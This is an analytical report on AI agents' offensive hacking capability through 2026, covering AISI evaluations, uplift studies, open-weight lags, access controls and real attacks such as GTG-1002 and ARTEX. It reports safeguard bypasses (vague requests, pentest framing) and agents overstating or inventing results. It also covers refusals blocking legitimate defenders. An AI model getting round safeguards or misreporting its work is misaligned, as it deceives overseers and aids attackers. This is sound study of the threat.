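Starting from Sonnet 4.5 makes the forecast look somewhat worse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes that model as below the frontier for hacking, so starting from a stronger model would have brought the forecast dates forward. But for the faster trend to reach eight hours by April 2026, the starting horizon would have had to be nearly three hours instead of 16 minutes.

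A jump of 4.9 doublings in seven months is not enough to establish a new doubling time of 1.4 months, because the calculation uses only two models, one of them below the frontier, and treats a single jump as a steady rate. GPT-5.5 also came out well above the old trend, so the jump was not limited to one developer. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two models above the old trend were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

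Mythos Preview's horizon is also uncertain. Suppose a model reliably completes 61% of eight-hour tasks and never completes the others. It would still complete all six tasks in a random sample about one time in twenty. The six perfect scores show that 45 minutes is much too low, but they don't determine the true figure.

*The AI security landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls the performance of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on hacking tasks extraordinary, but discusses both models under the heading "Frontier AI Capabilities Remain on Trend". AISI's reading of METR's data gives this view some support for software, since adding Mythos Preview only shortens the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4, but AISI's hacking results contradict it. Hacking ability may have jumped further than software ability, or AISI's six long tasks may have been unusually easy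 for these models.

*The Customer Is the Builder* applies a similar check to software horizons, fitting the trend to older models and comparing it with newer ones. It cautions that this only tests how well the trend has held so far. Likewise, the eight-hour result shows that AISI's trend was too slow for early 2026, but not what the rate will be in 2027.

### Why the suite stopped working

The perfect scores also left AISI without a good way to measure the strongest models, because the curve can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. If a model completes every task, a horizon of 20 hours fits its results about as well as one of 200 hours.

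AISI estimates the uncertainty by drawing random samples from its tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon, 1,000 times for each model. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the upper ends of the resulting ranges are very high because a sample with hardly any failures places almost no upper limit on the horizon. The lower ends are more informative.

METR has the same problem with software tasks, so it excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from its trend fits. This keeps out unreliable estimates, but it also removes the strongest models, so the estimated doubling time will be too long if progress has recently sped up.

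The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes AISI's horizons too short. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six long tasks on every attempt under the limit, and completed the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on AISI's first two ranges. Each tenfold increase in computing effort added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. In Lyptus's tests, raising the budget to ten million tokens lengthened GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a third-party summary.

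AISI found that recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the token limit shortens their horizons by a larger proportion. This flattens the trend line and makes the doubling time too long. A limit that shortened every horizon by the same proportion would leave the doubling time unchanged. AISI keeps the limit because it makes results comparable over time, and because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI also uses a simple scaffold, which lowers the horizons too.

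There are only six long tasks, and they may be easier for models than most eight-hour hacking jobs, which would make the estimated horizons too long, or harder, which would make them too short. A larger set would reduce this error, but it would not help much with the strongest models unless some of the new tasks were hard enough for them to fail.

Errors in the human times could also bias the trend in either direction. AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. If experts overestimate how long those tasks take, the best models' horizons will look too long and the doubling time too short, and underestimates have the opposite effect. Even the real timings could mislead, because the experts AISI timed may have been unusually fast or slow.

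Like competition puzzles, the suite's tasks cover only some of the skills an attacker needs, so the horizons probably overstate what a model could do in a defended network. The effect on the doubling time is less clear, because models may be improving faster or slower at the skills the suite leaves out.

AISI can add longer tasks, but timing people on them quickly gets expensive. Models would go from eight-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks in 2.3 doublings, or about 11 months at AISI's February 2026 rate. Timing ten experts on one 40-hour task means paying for 400 hours of skilled work, and a reliable estimate needs many such tasks. If a test also takes months to build, models can improve a good deal before it is ready. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, slightly more than one doubling time at that rate.

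The suite is still useful for weaker models. In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 of the suite's 96 tasks, using that subset to allow comparison with earlier results. Only eight of the 70 were at expert level, but the models failed often enough for the comparison to be informative. When AISI repeated it with all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

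Other evaluators have run into the same problem. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, argues that evaluations of hacking ability will have to become much more sophisticated to stay relevant. Tests that measure only attack also leave out the help the same models give defenders.

### What forecasters expected

AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. This is the clearest dated forecast that has come due. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Sky News that no model had been expected to solve the test until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

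The faulty router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, which may explain why they beat this forecast. But CursDeGuvernare reported that progress also outran AISI's other forecasts in 2026, even as AISI kept raising them, and the router can't explain those misses.

These errors were all in the same direction. If AISI's forecasts had merely been imprecise, some would have predicted too much progress, so AISI was probably underestimating the pace systematically. But the evidence covers one organisation and less than a year, and journalists are more likely to report a test that models beat early than one that lasted as long as expected.

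One possible cause is that people extend the average rate of the past few years while the rate is rising. A forecaster who assumed a doubling time of eight months in late 2025 was relying partly on the slower progress of 2023. Narayan offered a reason to expect further acceleration, saying that models now improve partly because AI helps to refine them, where before only people did this work. If so, each generation of models speeds up the improvement of the next, and forecasts that assume a constant doubling time would keep giving dates that are too late. But faster progress in 2026 could also have come from larger budgets or better training, and Narayan's remark isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

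*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls the pace since April 2026 "striking" and sees no sign yet of a slowdown. This is a weaker claim than a prediction that the acceleration will continue. AISI made the statement when it published the Zero Energy results, and it had said in May that it does not use ranges to estimate time horizons because it had only two. A solved range shows that a model has passed a certain level of difficulty, but not how many doublings separate that level from the last one.

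According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the capability shown on Zero Energy. In July, AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, that lag would end between January and April 2027. Haigh's forecast allows more time, which seems sensible because AISI warned that its July figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

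### Why a scanner has no time horizon

Even a perfect measurement of agents' horizons wouldn't show when agents overtake conventional tools, because conventional tools have no horizon. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for the system being tested. This is roughly true for agents, though AISI notes that they struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. It isn't true for fuzzers. A fuzzer can find in an hour a memory error that might take a person weeks to spot, but fuzzers also ran on Firefox for years without trying the kind of oversized table that would have exposed a bug, which a person could write in minutes.

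An evaluator could run a fuzzer on every task and fit the same curve, but the resulting horizon would mean little because it would depend so heavily on the chosen success rate. If the fuzzer's success hardly depended on how long the tasks take people, *k* would be close to zero. At *k* = 0.1, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4¹⁰, or about a millionth of it. A fuzzer with a 50% horizon of a month would then have an 80% horizon of a few seconds.

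Conventional tools probably affect the measurement through the human times instead. A security expert would normally do a reverse-engineering task with a disassembler and perhaps a symbolic-execution tool. If a better tool let experts finish every task in half the time, every agent's horizon would halve, even though the agents had not changed. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can therefore do, at the stated success rate, a task that takes an expert with ordinary tools a working day. The horizon gives some indication of how much of the operator's work the agent can take over, but not of whether the agent finds flaws that the expert would miss or costs less per success.

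## Who can use them: novices and freely downloadable models

Anyone can download Metasploit for free, but using it well takes training. If agents can make the decisions a trained operator makes now, many more people could carry out an attack, provided they can get a good enough agent.

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that computers have separated ability from skill, and that AI is widening the gap. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. That was partly bravado, but hacking at their level took real skill, while "script kiddies", who run attack programs written by other people, need very little. Schneier thinks AI will add many more people like them, and that they are dangerous partly because they lack the long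 training that teaches professionals a code of conduct.

The number of novice attackers affects total harm, because more attackers will reach more of the organisations whose defences are weak. It matters little to a single company if the attackers all use similar agents, because a defence that stops one of them will generally stop the others.

### Novices with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, some novices and some with a technical background, attempted three start-to-finish attack chains, which together involved network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's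 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half had no AI.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Estimates of this effect, called uplift, were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. If *n*₁ people with AI complete a chain at a rate of *p*₁, and *n*₂ people without it at a rate of *p*₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

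$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If half the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and completion rates were near 50%, the margin of error would be 22 points. An observed gain of 18 points would then be consistent with anything from a loss of 4 to a gain of 40. A trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect only if the effect were about 32 points. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, so those couldn't reveal much difference either, but the failures do show that the chat models of 2025 were not enough to get people through a difficult attack.

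AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that using the models taught people some basics or encouraged them to carry on. Help with the early steps makes little difference to an attack that fails at a later step, but it could lead more people to try.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. The comparison covers only people who finished, so it could understate the gain in speed if AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly. Refusals also held people back. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

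### Agents on the same challenges

In a second study, which RAND published in June 2026, researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Who attempted the challenges | 157 people, half of them with AI | Claude Code, with slight human supervision |
| Models | Frontier models of 2025, used as chatbots | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, used as agents |
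| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | Solved |
| Total cost of model use | – | Under $20 |

RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges, with no security expertise. The strongest evidence is that the researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

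But no novices took part in the second study, which compares agents with the people in the first study, who had chatbots or no AI. It shows that an agent can do the technical work, but not that a novice would get the same result from it. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise when the agent was stuck. A novice might give up too early or keep waiting for a process that had crashed. Real attackers also have to choose a target, avoid detection and profit from the break-in, none of which the challenges tested.

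The second study also replaced both the models and the way people used them, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting the model run commands itself. The runs weren't all independent either. In one case, a model built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. RAND warns that agents could do the same on a real system whose owner has not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack.

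Despite these weaknesses, the study is strong evidence that the operator needs less technical skill than in 2025, though it doesn't measure how much less.

### People working with AI

*Script Kiddie Uplift* compared people helped by a model with people who had only the internet. Those with a model's help completed more steps in seven of eight tasks. A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with help would do better than one without it. The 95% interval, 46% to 72%, included 50%, which would mean no effect.

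Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who worked both with and without help, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain may be chance. If the researchers ranked people by their results without help, the bottom group would include some who had a bad day and would probably have improved anyway.

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition on the HackTheBox platform, tested agents working under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the 120 teams with agents solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less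 skilled ones. Both findings could be true if agents helped weaker teams solve more challenges but slowed them down.

The organisers did not randomly assign teams to use agents, so teams that entered with one may already have been more committed or more skilled. NeuroGrid is therefore weaker causal evidence than RAND's first trial, though the AI it tested is closer to what attackers can now use.

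### Eight models and a beginner's prompt

The security company Forescout tested models with simple prompts that an inexperienced attacker might write. In early 2025, it tested more than 50 models as chatbots. Of these, 55% failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, it repeated the four tasks with eight newer models, this time as agents with access to a terminal.

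All eight models found the flaws in two short pieces of code. Four wrote a working exploit for the easier of two practice programs, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, also wrote one for the harder program. Forescout had picked strong models for the second round, so the improvement over the 2025 average looks larger than it would for typical models. The tasks were also small and came from public collections, which the models may have seen in training.

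Forescout then asked the models to find a serious flaw in OpenNDS, software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Each model had five attempts. Opus 4.6 succeeded in three, Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 in one each, and the other five models in none. Of the 40 runs, 35 failed, mostly because the model reported a flaw that wasn't real or couldn't be exploited. A novice would struggle to tell such a report from a real find. But in one run, Opus 4.6 found a flaw that Forescout's own experts had missed when they examined the software by hand.

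Better scaffolds can do some of the checking. Forescout ran RAPTOR, an open-source framework that combines Claude agents with code analysers including CodeQL, on a newer version of OpenNDS. It began with 72 warnings and discarded 66. Another agent tested the remaining six against a running copy and kept two, both real and previously unknown flaws. CodeQL had flagged both at the start, so much of the agents' contribution was sorting its warnings, which an operator would otherwise need training to do.

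Human operators can still help. In 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's predecessor passed an exploit task with a researcher relaying commands. Gemini 3 Pro later failed the same task as an agent. Forescout suspects that the researcher had corrected small mistakes of the kind that distracted the agent from its plan.

### How long until anyone can download it

Novices can use only the agents available to them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its users and ban them. It can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and it can't take those copies back.

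In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the four-month-older Opus 4.6 on self-contained tasks. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the self-contained tasks but did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model even when it was released.

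Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier model. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports an American government evaluation that covered science, mathematics and coding as well as hacking.

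Adding these lags to a starting date gives a rough forecast. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones came out in April 2026, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came out in December.

| Estimate | Lag in months | April 2026 capability | December 2026 capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 | August–November 2026 | April–July 2027 |
| AISI, models of 2025 | 6–10 | October 2026–February 2027 | June–October 2027 |
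| Barry | 6–7 | October–November 2026 | June–July 2027 |
| Signal and Syntax, several fields | 8 | December 2026 | August 2027 |

These dates assume that the lag stays the same, that developers keep releasing their best models for download, and that a model with similar test scores would be as useful in an attack. The last column counts from the publication of AISI's results, although the lag is measured between model releases. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September would make that column's dates three months earlier. AISI's caution that its lag may not hold for the jumps of April 2026 applies directly to the first forecast.

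The forecast for April's capability can already be checked. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI was about to release for download. CAISI (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI later released the parameters. Measured by the first full solve, the lag was only about three months.

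But Kimi K3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview. The open-weight model had reproduced the most publicised April result early, though less reliably. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while Mythos Preview had averaged 22 in April. It also remained far behind the best models at writing exploits. It failed to write one that ran an attacker's code for any of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best models succeeded on 20 on average.

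By November, an open-weight model had succeeded at a different exploit task. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each, in what Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as a controlled test. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but OpenAI expected less capable models to acquire this kind of ability within a few years, and at least one of them already has it for Firefox.

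### Identity checks and refusals

Companies have tried to give defenders a head start by limiting who can use their strongest models. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests to general models. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. Applicants have to prove their identity and sign legal statements about how they will use the models. OpenAI monitors their activity, and individual users have had to log in with a hardware security key since September 2026.

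OpenAI tested how often its models carry out requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual filters and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The general model will therefore almost always refuse an ordinary customer who asks directly, even with the filters removed.

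That doesn't show what happens when someone tries to get around the refusals. Forescout found that methods for bypassing them still work and circulate on criminal forums, though GPT-5.3-Codex refused both of Forescout's exploit tasks. Zorz reports in *Low-skilled attacker used Claude and Codex AI agents to breach 14 companies* that the low-skilled attacker got past most safeguards on the two coding agents with vague requests.

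Critics say the restrictions hold back defenders more than attackers. A criminal can lie, use a stolen account or download an open-weight model, while a hospital's security team follows the rules and waits for approval. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Even approved users of the earlier GPT-5.5 Cyber could expect it to complete only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and security researchers complained about it.

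The case for restrictions is that a few months' head start is valuable if defenders use it. While Mythos Preview was unavailable to the public, Mozilla used it to fix hundreds of flaws. Organisations without access benefit when others fix the software they run, but they still have to secure their own networks. The complaint seems right for them, unless they can get the same help from an open-weight model.

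Schneier thinks monitoring by the large companies could help for "a few months at best", because people will share unrestricted models as they once shared hacking tools. He seems roughly right about the time, given the measured lags. But he exaggerates when he says smaller open models are already as good as the best closed ones, since Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best closed models later that month.

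### The price of running a large model

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Qwen3.5, one of the open-weight models Forescout tested, has 397 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 397 gigabytes of memory, more than ten times what a top gaming graphics card has. Few novices own hardware with that much memory, so most would have to pay a hosting company.

AISI calculated that 100 million tokens on The Last Ones would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised rates. Failed runs raise the cost of each completed attack. If Kimi K3 cost as much per run as GLM-5.2, its success rate of one in ten would mean about $460 per completed attack, still far less than the cost of 20 hours of an expert's time.

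Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If an open-weight model could do the same with as many tokens, the run would cost about $34 at GLM-5.2's rate, instead of $168. More capable models may cost more per token, but the price would have to rise a great deal to deter a criminal who expected a ransom. A study led by Princeton researchers found that even a small computing budget can noticeably improve a hacking agent.

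Low prices help defenders too. In tests by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model 81%, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, said this gives defenders a strong reason to choose open-weight models, and that restricting closed models may be less effective than their developers had hoped.

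## Attacks on real systems

In 2025, attackers began using language models for more than advice. That August, Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) reported that someone had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 companies. Claude gathered information on the victims, helped break into their networks, chose data to steal and wrote the threats. In October, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* described this as automating "the entire cyberattack process", but Anthropic later wrote that people had stayed closely involved and directed the work.

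### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign with much less human involvement. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. If that means four or five, the group got into about one in seven of its targets.

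Human operators chose the targets. Several copies of Claude then mapped each network, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators still decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. If the longer jobs needed the longer reviews, people accounted for 3% to 5% of the time in these examples. One operator could then supervise about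 20 such jobs at once, if the reviews never overlapped.

The 80% to 90% figure may be too high for the campaign as a whole, because Anthropic can see only what happened through Claude, not the work the operators did with other software. The group also had to build the framework that ran the agents.

The group relied overwhelmingly on free, ordinary tools, such as network scanners, password crackers, database attack programs and software for analysing compiled code. The code it wrote itself mostly connected these tools to Claude. Anthropic later gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, even though the attackers used about as many techniques as a typical medium-risk attacker. Anthropic thought the campaign stood out because an agent combined the techniques.

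Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders cannot verify most of this account, because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file names, that other investigators use to look for the same intruder. Some security researchers doubted the account for that reason. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the account, since it argues in the same report that defenders need Claude. But a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left out the invented results and the small number of break-ins.

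### ARTEX

The attacks of 2026 are easier to check because several organisations have studied the same tool, ARTEX. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 published this open-source penetration-testing framework in July. The operator gives it a target and an objective, and it splits the job among agents that run existing security tools, as Shivam describes in *ARTEX explained*. It has no model of its own, so the operator must connect one.

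On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common on the attackers' installations that the FBI analysed. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, their low price and the lack of visible safeguards when attackers described the work as penetration testing.

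iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives the most detail on the known cases.

| Attackers | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-speaking attacker, who also used Claude Code | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| A gang in South Korea, seven of whose suspected members police arrested | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly with ARTEX |
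| Storm-0940, a group aligned with China | More than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software | At least 162 customers compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |

In all four cases, investigators have named ARTEX as a tool the attackers used, so the use of an agent is about as well established as it can be from outside. The damage is less certain. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the ConnectWise attackers tried to enter the Microsoft accounts of 2,250 customers. Several news reports give that figure as the number of customers the attackers gained access to. The 162 confirmed victims are about 7% of that number, though investigators may not have found every victim.

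Reports about Vapor Panda differ even more. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both that figure and the "at least nine" come from accounts of findings by CrowdStrike, a security company, and may rest on different definitions of a breach. Because the two figures are so far apart, the case is better evidence of how many targets a group can try to breach with agents than of how many it can breach.

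In the FBI's most quoted finding, some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* points out that these were the fastest cases, not the average. The South Korean institutions also lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

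Amazon recorded agents on decoy systems it runs to attract attackers, and had only moderate confidence that the tool was ARTEX. The largest campaign it saw between 3 October and 5 November stole access keys for commercial AI models and used them to run its search for more keys. Amazon couldn't verify the successes the agents reported on other systems, and GTG-1002 gives good reason not to trust an agent's own count of its victims without checking it.

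The earlier estimates of what an attack costs are based on the attacker paying for the model, but with this kind of theft the victim pays. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, handled several such cases in 2026. The fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Criminals also resell stolen access, so even an attacker who pays may get a discount.

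On 8 October, ARTEX's developer removed the original from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and said he intended it only for authorised tests. Copies and a paid version still circulate. In November, the security company Check Point found 1,608 installations that anyone could reach over the internet, though nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

Zhang and colleagues defended the release of their agent in 2024 by comparing it with Metasploit. ARTEX was a similar framework released for a stronger generation of models, and criminals were using it within about a month. That isn't enough to refute the defence, because criminals use Metasploit too, and these cases don't show how much ARTEX helped honest testers. But taking down the original did little to stop the abuse.

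### Countershift and the attack on the DWP

The American government responded with Countershift, first reported in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026). Officials call it a "whole-of-government effort" to protect critical infrastructure. The campaign offers advice rather than investigating or raiding attackers. It started on 30 November, will run for 90 days and involves all 55 FBI field offices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*.

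Much of the advice is about speed. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* explains that organisations should, for example, decide in advance who can act in an emergency and know how to disable a stolen access key. On 1 December, CISA, the American agency for civilian cyber defence, added that it had seen intruders use ARTEX and four similar frameworks to "accelerate and scale intrusions". CISA's statement is direct evidence that agents are in use, whereas Countershift by itself shows only that the government is worried.

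The evidence for the best-known British case is much weaker. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an intrusion attempt on the night of 26 November and took some of its services offline, but payments continued as normal. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that the department confirmed a deliberate attack but found no evidence that anyone's personal details had been compromised.

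On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not identified the tools, the methods or the attackers, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating his assessment as a forensic finding. Burnham may have seen unpublished evidence, but until investigators release it, the attack remains a suspected use of AI. Even if he is right, the attackers could have used AI only to write a convincing email.

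### From a patch to an attack

Attackers have long manually compared software from before and after a fix to find the flaw and write an exploit for it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) reported that one group of attackers had automated the whole process.

The team found an exposed server running a framework called exploit_agent. The framework connected several language models, compared popular web applications before and after each patch to look for the patched flaw, then wrote an exploit and launched it. The server also held data stolen from victims. One of its files had comments in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved.

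*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports this as a first, but "fully automated" applies to a fairly narrow job. Criminals have long used scripts to attack thousands of websites with an exploit that somebody else wrote. With exploit_agent, which its operator labelled "pilot", the model also wrote the exploit, a task that used to take a skilled person. The software's makers had already found and fixed the flaws, so a website that installed the patch quickly enough was safe from them.

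The use of AI is less certain in the attacks on PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Attackers exploited two linked flaws in the program in late August, and researchers used AI to write working exploits within a day. Four days later, somebody attacked hundreds of organisations. Google thinks this attacker probably used AI, according to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*. The researchers had shown that AI could write the exploit, but a skilled person could also have written it in four days.

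In a third case, a defender's AI research agent, built by Hacktron, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that one group of attackers exploited it within four days of the public disclosure and five more within seven. They stole data and installed spyware and cryptocurrency miners. Investigators have confirmed that an agent found the flaw but not that the attackers used one, and the disclosure gave the attackers the information they needed either way.

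None of these is a confirmed case of attackers using a model to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offered two explanations in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*: models aren't yet good enough to find important zero-days, or attackers are using models to find them and keeping them secret. He thought the second less likely.

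The first explanation is hard to believe given the flaws models found in Firefox and the Linux kernel. More likely, most attackers lack access to the strongest models and don't need zero-days, because so many systems still have known flaws. Spies who found a zero-day with a model would also have good reason to use it sparingly.

Some AI-written exploits are useless. After official patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. Defenders still had to spend time checking each one.

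### Why more exploited flaws don't prove that agents caused them

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 30 September 2026, reports that disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The group saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

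The number of exploited flaws can rise without any change in how attackers work, because

exploited flaws = disclosed flaws × share exploited

If attackers always exploited one in every 431 disclosed flaws, they would exploit about 12 of those disclosed in January and about 25 of those disclosed in August. Defenders' agents probably caused part of the increase in disclosures, so AI may have contributed to the rise in exploitation even if no attacker used it.

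Google's averages also make it possible to separate zero-days from flaws that attackers exploited only after disclosure.

| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 | up 67% |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | up 38% |
| Already disclosed | 2.6 | 6.6 | about 2.5 times |

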